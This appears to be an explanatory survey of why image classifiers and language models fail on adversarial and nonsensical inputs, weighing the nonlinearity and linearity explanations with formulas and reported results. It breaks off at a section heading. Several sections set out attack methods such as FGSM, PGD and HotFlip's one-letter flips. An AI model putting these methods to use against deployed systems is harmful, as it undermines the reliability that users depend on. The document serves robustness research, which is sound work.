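# Why language models fail on adversarial and nonsensical inputs: the nonlinearity, averaging and regularisation explanations

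## Adversarial inputs, nonsensical inputs and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it the same as before. A nonsensical input, such as an image of pure noise, a run of scrambled words or a question cut to one word, has no valid answer or meaning, and the model fails by giving any definite answer. Most of the early research on both failures used image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next, also fail in both ways, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

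The best-known image case comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They changed photographs so slightly that the difference is hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every changed picture in their display an ostrich. In text, the change is visible but trivial. *HotFlip* (2017), by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, tested a network that sorts news stories by topic. The network gave a 57% probability of world news to a story about the township of Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". When one letter was changed, turning "mood" into "mooP", the network gave a 95% probability of science and technology.

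Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested nonsensical images, which they called "rubbish class examples", in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it put more than half of its probability on a single digit for 98.35% of them. Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested nonsensical text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), using a model that answers questions by picking a phrase out of a passage. In one passage, Nikola Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question is what Tesla spent it on. They deleted the question's least important words one at a time, for as long as the answer stayed the same, until only "did" remained. The model still picked "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence had risen from 0.78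 to 0.91.

### Basic terms

A classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 88% and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Because the probabilities always add up to one, a digit classifier with no "none of these" class must divide all its probability among the digits even when the image is noise, and the best it can do is divide it evenly.

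The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, usually as $-\log p$ of the correct answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it. The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the loss (or a logit) changes as each input coordinate changes. For a small change $\eta$ to an input $x$, the loss $J$ changes by approximately $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. The model is locally linear where this approximation is almost exact, and much of the dispute over adversarial examples is about how far from an input the approximation remains accurate.

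A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares of the coordinate changes. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit shifts by 0.1, the change has a max norm of 0.1 but an $L_2$ norm of 2.8, so the same change can look tiny or sizeable depending on the norm. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm.

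Regularisation covers anything in training that favours simpler or smoother functions. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, which keeps units from depending too closely on one another. Adversarial training adds inputs perturbed to be hard for the current model. Ensembling is a different technique that combines the predictions of several separately trained models, in the hope that their errors cancel.

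### From text to next-token probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in order. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's row in a large table of numbers. That row is a vector called the token's embedding, and from this point on the network handles only vectors.

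One vector sits at each token position, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head uses dot products to score the current position against itself and all earlier ones, then applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to one. It linearly transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the current position's vector. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function to every number, and multiplying by a second matrix. In modern models, a normalisation step rescales the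 vector before attention and again before the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them.

A transformer thus combines linear operations (the additions and the matrices) with nonlinear ones (the attention weights, the normalisation and the feed-forward function). Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are a sum of contributions from each head and each feed-forward layer, but each contribution depends nonlinearly on the text. The design alone doesn't show whether a trained transformer is "too linear" or "too nonlinear" near a given input, so researchers have to measure this. Ferrando and colleagues also repeat an older observation that networks with such additions behave like ensembles of shallower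 networks, one for each path through the layers. Those paths share weights and train together, so this is not ensembling in the sense above.

### Discrete input, sequential output

An attacker can change a pixel by a thousandth, but can only replace a token or leave it unchanged. The loss varies smoothly with the embeddings, so the input gradient still exists, but a step along it usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token. The gradient can therefore only help to rank the available replacements, and the limit on the perturbation becomes a maximum number of edits.

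An edit that is small for a reader may be large for the model. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making meaning-preserving edits, explains that a typo splits a common word into unusual fragments and that a change of capitals alone can produce different tokens. Many researchers therefore require an edit to preserve the meaning instead of limiting its distance from the original text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a perturbed sentence counts as adversarial if it keeps its original meaning and the language model misclassifies it. Somebody then has to judge whether the meaning has changed, and even a small edit can change it. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the model's verdict.

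The output differs too. A classifier returns one label, whereas a language model assigns a probability to a whole text, as a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ the product is

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \cdot P(b \mid a) \cdot P(c \mid a, b)$$

When a model generates text, each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad token early on can alter everything after it. Failure may then mean a higher loss, a different continuation or a false answer, and these may not occur together. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted encyclopedia passages in six ways and fed them to small models of the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At a corruption rate of 30%, random token swaps and random word swaps changed GPT-2's generated text by almost the same amount (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the loss was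 8.57 for token swaps and 7.38 for word swaps. A theory that explains one measure may therefore fail to explain the other.

### How the three explanations arose

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning, and Ebrahimi and colleagues trace them to work on linear spam filters in 2004. The puzzle in 2013 was why networks that recognised objects very well failed under changes that people could hardly see. Szegedy and colleagues called the functions these networks learn "fairly discontinuous". They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every input, much as rational numbers lie near every real number.

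A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues listed the speculative causes proposed at the time. The main proposed cause was extreme nonlinearity, meaning that the learned function bends so sharply that a tiny change to the input can move it into another class. This was "perhaps combined with" two other causes. One was insufficient model averaging, on the idea that single networks have quirks that averaging over many networks would remove. The other was insufficient regularisation, meaning that training lets the network fit its data with a needlessly erratic function.

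Goodfellow and colleagues rejected all three explanations, arguing that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. That argument makes the older explanations "unnecessary", to use their word, but does not show that they are false, since a failure with one sufficient cause can have others as well. They also tested averaging and several regularisers directly, and those tests are stronger evidence about the averaging and regularisation explanations than the linearity argument is. All of their tests used image classifiers.

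### Four facts to explain

Small, deliberate changes to almost any input can make a model err. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In text, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues made their news classifier mislabel 98% of the stories, and in a related test it altered about 4% of the characters on average. People's median accuracy on the altered stories fell only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a word-level classifier of film reviews and allowed only one or two swaps between words of similar meaning, they succeeded on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Whether a small change to a text is enough to cause an error therefore depends on which edits count as small. Both text classifiers predate today's language models, and neither was a transformer.

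Random noise of the same size rarely causes these errors. In the 2013 digit tests, crafted changes produced 100% error, while noise of about equal strength left it near 2.4%, hardly above the rate on clean digits. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size. The contrast is weaker in text. Chan and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the tokens in each passage, either with tokens chosen using the input gradient or with random ones at the same positions. Crafted swaps raised the loss more than random ones in all six models tested. GPT-2's loss was 3.92 on clean text, 4.81 after random swaps and 5.38 after crafted ones, so random swaps raised it about three fifths as much as crafted ones. A random swap is not a small change in embedding space, and a stray word is hard for anyone to predict, so part of the extra loss is probably warranted.

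Inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others too, which is called transfer. In the 2013 digit tests, the error on other models ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on which model the changes were made for and which one received them, and larger changes raised it. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models that fail on the same input often agree on the wrong class, which is hard to explain if each model's errors come from its own quirks. For language models, *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes altered maths problems that caused errors in several models, though in different ways. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model relied too much on irrelevant details, while smaller models failed in step-by-step reasoning. The altered problems were also more complex, so the models may have failed because the problems were harder, and not because of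 the kind of transfer seen in images.

Models can also be confident on meaningless inputs. The digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested on noise had an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. When Feng and colleagues gave people the shortened reading-comprehension questions, their score fell from 80.58 to 31.72 out of 100, but the model's answers did not change. But an input that is nonsense to a person may still carry information. Carter (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found image classifiers that stayed confident with 95% of the picture masked, and the leftover patterns were valid statistical regularities of the benchmark. Incomplete questions may also carry information. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the detail that identified the subject of each of 142 factual questions. Five open-weight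 models asked for clarification only 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions, so nearly half of the guesses were right.

In the older experiments, "confidence" is a probability that the model computes, whereas in studies of chatbots it mostly means whether the reply accepts the question. Arena, a platform that compares language models, has published results on 100 incoherent questions built from genuine technical terms. The share that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, covering models up to early 2026. Three language models judged the replies, and one of them was also the top scorer, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Even so, architecture alone can't easily explain such a wide gap among models of broadly similar design, which suggests that differences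 in training play a part.

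## The view that networks are too nonlinear

### The 2013 argument

Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks lack a kind of smoothness that many older methods rely on, where inputs very close to a training example also get the right label. They began with a standard argument for deep networks, that a stack of nonlinear layers lets a network give sensible labels to inputs far from any training example. For example, a network can learn to label two photographs of the same chair from different angles as a chair, even though they may differ in nearly every pixel. The argument assumes that the network is also right very close to its training examples, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows.

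On this view, the flexibility that lets a network generalise far from its training data also lets its function bend sharply near that data, and ordinary training does not prevent this. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes this to the wide gap around every training image. A network can do well on new images from the same source whatever its function does at very small scales inside those gaps.

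To find the failures, Szegedy and colleagues posed a search problem. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a network $f$ that outputs a label, and a chosen wrong label $l$. The task is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they instead minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$, a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label, and searched for a weight $c$ at which the network assigned the label $l$. This method would be exact if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a network's loss is not, so the changes they found may be larger than the smallest ones that exist.

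"Intriguing properties of neural networks" described these errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. In one test, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large made it mislabel every digit. The paper compared the errors to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number even though a number drawn at random is almost never rational. If errors were spread like this, a network could score well on any test set and still have an error next to every test image.

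The comparison can't be exact, because a network's logits vary continuously with its input. If a wrong class has the highest logit at one point, it also does in some small region around that point, so every pocket has some volume. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged they did not know how often such errors occur.

Pockets also poorly describe failures on nonsensical inputs. In the 2014 noise test by Goodfellow and colleagues, nearly every random sample produced a confident error. The first half of the 2013 argument fits these failures better, since a network that readily labels inputs far from its training data will probably label noise too.

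### Transfer between networks trained on different data

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the pockets depend on the training sample. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They then altered the test images until the first network got every one wrong, which took an average distortion of 0.062 (the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1). The second network got 5.9% of the altered images wrong, compared with 2.4% for images with random noise of similar size. When they scaled up the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

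If pockets were accidents of one network's starting weights and training sample, a point inside one network's pocket would be an ordinary point for another, and crafted changes would harm the second network no more than noise does. This is nearly true at the smaller distortion, where the crafted changes added only 3.5 percentage points of error, but clearly false at the larger one.

The enlarged changes are also evidence against small, isolated pockets of error in the first network. That network still misclassified 100% of the images after the changes had grown well past the size needed to fool it. If each error were a tiny pocket, many of the enlarged changes would have overshot it. The errors seem instead to fill wide regions that lie in particular directions from each image.

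A third network, with different layer sizes but the same training half as the first, got 98% of the enlarged examples wrong. So in this test, sharing data mattered more than sharing a design. Different networks might learn similar bends from similar data, but then the bends are no longer quirks, and defenders of the nonlinear view would have to explain why the data produce them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks learn similar linear functions instead. In the 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues had also fooled purely linear classifiers with changes about as small as those that fooled the deeper networks, which hinted at a linear explanation. Nonlinearity is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, although it could still cause many of those found in deep networks.

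### Counting linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides the most direct later support for the nonlinear view. Its method applies to networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. Each switch starts a new linear piece, usually with a different slope.

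The method finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a ReLU unit switches on or off. If a unit's value changes sign, from $a$ at one end of the line to $b$ at the other, it crosses zero $a/(a-b)$ of the way along. In the paper's small example, a network with two ReLU units scores a loan applicant as age rises from 20 to 30 and income from $30,000 to $50,000. The first unit's value goes from −1 to 2, so it switches on a third of the way along. The second unit's goes from 4 to −2, so it switches off at two thirds. These two switches cut the line into three pieces. In a deeper network, the method repeats this calculation for the next layer within each piece, because the earlier layers are linear there.

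Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from each test image to an adversarial version of it, and a second line to a randomly changed version at the same distance. They made the adversarial version with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction should raise the loss according to the input gradient. They then compared how many of the network's linear pieces each line crossed per unit of length. In one group of normally trained networks, the adversarial line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, because an image and its adversarial version do not lie on the same linear piece.

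The count alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Suppose a function has a thousand pieces whose slopes alternate between 1.00 and 1.01. A straight line fits it to within one per cent, whereas a function with a single kink, from a slope of 1 to a slope of −1, is far from straight. The linear explanation requires only that the function be nearly straight over the length of the perturbation, and it can be so with any number of small kinks. The explanation may even predict the higher count, because a step along the gradient changes the values inside the network more than a random step does. More units should therefore cross zero, even if each crossing has little effect.

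In another experiment in the same paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur averaged the gradient along the line from a black image to a test image, a common way to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. In their largest network, this line had about 14,000 pieces on average, but about 223 evenly spaced samples were enough to bring the average gradient within 5% of its exact value. This shows that describing the function's overall behaviour takes far fewer gradients than there are pieces. It does not prove that the function is nearly straight close to an image, because these lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation and errors can cancel in an average.

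Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the weakness in the count and also measured how much the gradient changed. On average, the gradient at the adversarial image differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. This is much better evidence of nonlinearity than the count, though a few extreme images could have raised the mean. If the difference is measured relative to the length of the original gradient, turning the gradient without lengthening it can change it by at most 200%, so an average above 250% means that the gradient often became longer. If it lengthens while keeping roughly the same direction, the loss rises faster than the linear estimate, and a straight step along the gradient still works as an attack.

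*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measured the gap between the true loss and its linear estimate. The gap was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones, in both normally and adversarially trained networks. The loss is therefore unusually nonlinear in adversarial directions, by a measure that does not depend on counting linear pieces.

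### Measuring and penalising curvature

Curvature takes account of how sharply a function turns. For the loss $\ell$, it comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 \ell / \partial x_i \partial x_j$, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. In a ReLU network the Hessian of each logit is zero inside every linear piece, however many pieces there are. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, avoided this problem by comparing gradients a finite distance $h$ apart along a direction $z$:

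$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

This captures the combined effect of all the kinks between the two points, which is the quantity that the piece count misses.

For ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, only a few of the 3,072 curvature eigenvalues were large. The input gradient tended to point towards the direction of greatest curvature, with an average alignment of 0.43, where 1 means parallel and two random directions would score about 0.02. After extra training on adversarial examples, the curvature fell sharply.

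They then compared FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. On a perfectly linear loss, one FGSM step is already the best possible attack under a max-norm budget, so any advantage of PGD comes from nonlinearity. With a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, FGSM cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%, and twenty steps of PGD cut it to 0.2%. After the adversarial training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. Recomputing the gradient therefore made a large difference in the ordinary network, but a single FGSM step was enough to make it wrong on 62% of the images.

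Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also worked out how curvature affects the smallest successful perturbation, for two classes and a loss that is approximately quadratic near the image. Let $g$ be the gradient, $\nu$ the greatest curvature, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the label. When the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature, the smallest perturbation has length

$$\|r^*\| = \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

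With $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 1, the distance is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature. It falls to 0.5 at $\nu = 4$ and to 0.33 at $\nu = 12$, so curvature makes the network easier to fool. A steep slope also makes it easier to fool, even without curvature. As the curvature approaches zero, the formula becomes $c/\|g\|$, so a linear loss with a gradient of length 10 has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1.

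"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" tests whether low curvature causes robustness by training networks with a penalty on $\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2$, where $z$ points along the sign of the gradient. The method, called CURE, was tested against 20-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
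|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples. An attack that used no gradients did no better than PGD against the WideResNet, so the penalty probably did more than make the gradients useless to an attacker. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) retested CURE with stronger attacks and a new implementation. CURE kept 45.43% accuracy, against 48.79% for adversarial training and 51.13% for the paper's own penalty on nonlinearity.

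Qin and colleagues defined nonlinearity as the largest error that the linear estimate makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x) \right|$$

The change in loss under any allowed perturbation is therefore at most $|\delta \cdot \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$. The two terms correspond closely to the rival explanations, since a linear model would have only the first and the second is due to bending. Their penalty reduces both. They also argued that, for standard losses, reducing $\gamma$ limits the first term as well, so better results under such a penalty do not show that bending alone caused the failures.

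The same difficulty affects CURE. Halving a network's loss function halves its gradient and Hessian, but makes the function no straighter. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) pointed out that robust networks have small gradients, which naturally lead to small Hessians. They proposed measuring curvature by dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, so that halving the function doesn't change the result. Networks trained to have low curvature by this measure were more robust than ordinary ones at similar accuracy. But the training also limited how much each layer could amplify its input, which restrains the slope as well as the curvature, and the theoretical bound behind the method doesn't cover the attention layers used in transformers.

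Work on curvature penalties has continued, mostly on small tasks. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, measured how fast a network's higher derivatives grow and penalised that growth in networks trained on handwritten digits and a toy problem. The penalty produced flatter functions and better-calibrated confidence than another smoothing method, with similar accuracy.

### The collapse of local linearity in fast adversarial training

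Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every training step needs several gradient calculations. Fast adversarial training uses a single FGSM step instead, but it sometimes fails abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD, a stronger attack, dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%.

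They also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. It also fell in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. A network therefore doesn't need many layers to become extremely nonlinear near its inputs.

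Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added a penalty on misaligned gradients, which prevented the collapse even over 200 passes through the data. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, so it separates bending from slope better than CURE does. The evidence that loss of linearity causes this failure is therefore quite strong. However, in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found in a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

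Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, followed the collapse in finer detail and found that their own measure of gradient alignment began to drop about 50 training batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. After a collapse, the network could withstand FGSM steps of some sizes but not others. In one network trained with steps of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy was high for steps of 6 but dropped sharply for steps of 2. This pattern resembles the 2013 pockets, with errors close to the image and correct labels further out in the same direction. But it resulted from training repeatedly against steps of one fixed size, so it does not show that ordinary networks have such pockets.

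Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine between the one-step attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69–77%. This supports the oldest part of the nonlinear view, that training can leave a network's behaviour near its data almost unconstrained. It did so here even though the training included adversarial examples.

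Preventing the collapse does not remove adversarial examples. Pan's corrected method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.62% for a different remedy, so both still fail on about half the images. Just before its collapse, the network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied had a gradient alignment of 0.95, close to perfect linearity, but its accuracy under PGD was still only 40.1%. Nonlinearity can't easily explain those errors, because the network had so little of it.

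## The view that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that even linear classifiers have adversarial examples, because tiny changes to many input coordinates can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly near their inputs.

### How small changes add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore give the same answer if no pixel changes by more than some small amount $\epsilon$.

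Suppose a model scores an image $x$ by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the results, which gives the dot product $w \cdot x$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes this score by exactly $w \cdot \eta$:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

To raise the score as far as the budget allows, an attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight, so $\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$. Every pixel then pushes the score up. If the weights have average size $m$, the total change is

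$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the average pixel moves the score by 0.0125, but all of them together move it by 9.8. If the score is the log-odds between two digits, as in logistic regression, a score of 4.9 means a probability of 99.3% for the right digit. Lowering the score by 9.8, to −4.9, reduces that probability to 0.7%.

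If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel. The change in the score averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are equally large, which is 0.35 here. The same digit would still have a probability of about 99%. Random changes are slightly more harmful when the weights differ in size, with a typical effect of 0.44 if the weights follow a bell curve.

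The worst change therefore has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a random change of the same size, where $n$ is the number of values in the input. That factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. It is the same whether size is measured by the max norm or the $L_2$ norm. This explains the contrast between crafted changes and noise in the 2013 digit tests.

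Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found a similar contrast when they split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a convolutional network on each. In the pairing of aeroplanes and cats, which they considered broadly representative, small crafted changes fooled the network on most images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, and even random changes ten times as large as the crafted one mostly failed to fool the network. Adding random noise during training didn't help much and made the network much less accurate.

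Sutton and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class fills a ball of radius 1 and a flat boundary runs midway between the two centres. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies very close to any plane through its centre, so when the centres are close together, nearly every point is also close to the boundary. If the centres are 0.1 apart in 10,000 dimensions and the points are evenly spread, their bounds imply that a crafted change of length 0.1 can flip the label of more than 99.999% of points, while a random change of up to that length has at most a 0.004% chance of causing an error. They proved similar results for curved boundaries, so the gap between random and worst-case changes is consistent with the linear explanation but doesn't show that linearity is the cause.

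### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but near a given input its input gradient plays the same part. If the loss $J$ is roughly linear there, the most damaging change within a max-norm budget is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. This is the formula for FGSM. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search repeated many. The linear estimate of the damage is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which corresponds to $\epsilon m n$ in the linear model. For logistic regression the method is exact, and no other change within the budget does more harm.

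Goodfellow and colleagues expected FGSM to work on deep networks because engineers build these networks from parts that behave linearly, which makes training easier. These parts include ReLU units and maxout units. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and Goodfellow's team used maxout networks in most of their tests. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units usually work best when most units stay in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

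| Model and images | Budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so its logits are exactly linear in the input. In a separate test with only 3s and 7s, a logistic regression model got 1.6% of the original digits wrong and 99% of the perturbed ones. The perturbations changed each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, so they are easy to see, although people can still read the digits. For GoogLeNet, which classifies photographs, changing each pixel by up to 0.007 was enough to change the label of an example image. On that network's input scale, this is the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

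The success of a single step suggests that the linear estimate is good enough to find many errors. A more direct test tracked the logits of a maxout network as one digit was moved further along the FGSM direction. The logits followed long straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. However, this test covered only one digit. In the 2018 curvature experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly recomputed the gradient also found many errors that a single FGSM step had missed.

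### Why the same input fools different models

On the linear view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. A perturbation raises another model's loss if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient, and a large enough $\epsilon$ then causes an error. An attack can therefore transfer between models that aren't very similar. In the worked example above, suppose a second model has weights of the same size but shares the first model's signs on only 60% of the pixels. The attack made for the first model still moves the second model's score by 1.96, more than five times the typical effect of random signs.

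Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained in the usual ways all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, which would explain why attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST and why different models often predict the same wrong class.

To test this idea, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and ran them through softmax regression and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored template. Softmax regression put 54.6% of the examples that the maxout network misclassified into the same wrong class, and the RBF network put 16.0% there. Much of this difference arose because the two models had different error rates. On examples that both the maxout network and softmax regression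 misclassified, the two chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%.

Two models choosing evenly and independently among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so even 54.3% is high. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model. Models may also agree because some digits look alike. A distorted 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0, and any reasonable model is likely to reflect that. The gap of about 30 points between the two shallow models is therefore better evidence of shared linear behaviour than the 84.6% alone. The 2014 paper also acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transferred.

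Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested the related claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point at which a network changed its label. They then searched for the nearest such point at right angles to the first direction, and continued in this way for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in ordinary networks the changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction. The boundary was usually close in random directions between these as well, although the measurements exclude directions in which the search left the valid pixel range before reaching a boundary.

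This is strong evidence against isolated pockets, but it doesn't fit a strictly linear network. In a linear model with ten classes, only nine differences between logits determine whether the correct class has the highest logit. Each step of such a search uses up one independent direction, so after nine steps, ignoring the limits on pixel values, no change at right angles to the earlier ones could alter the label. A network with 50 such directions must therefore have curved boundaries. Paiton and colleagues measured larger curvature within the adversarial directions than within random ones.

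### Confident answers to noise

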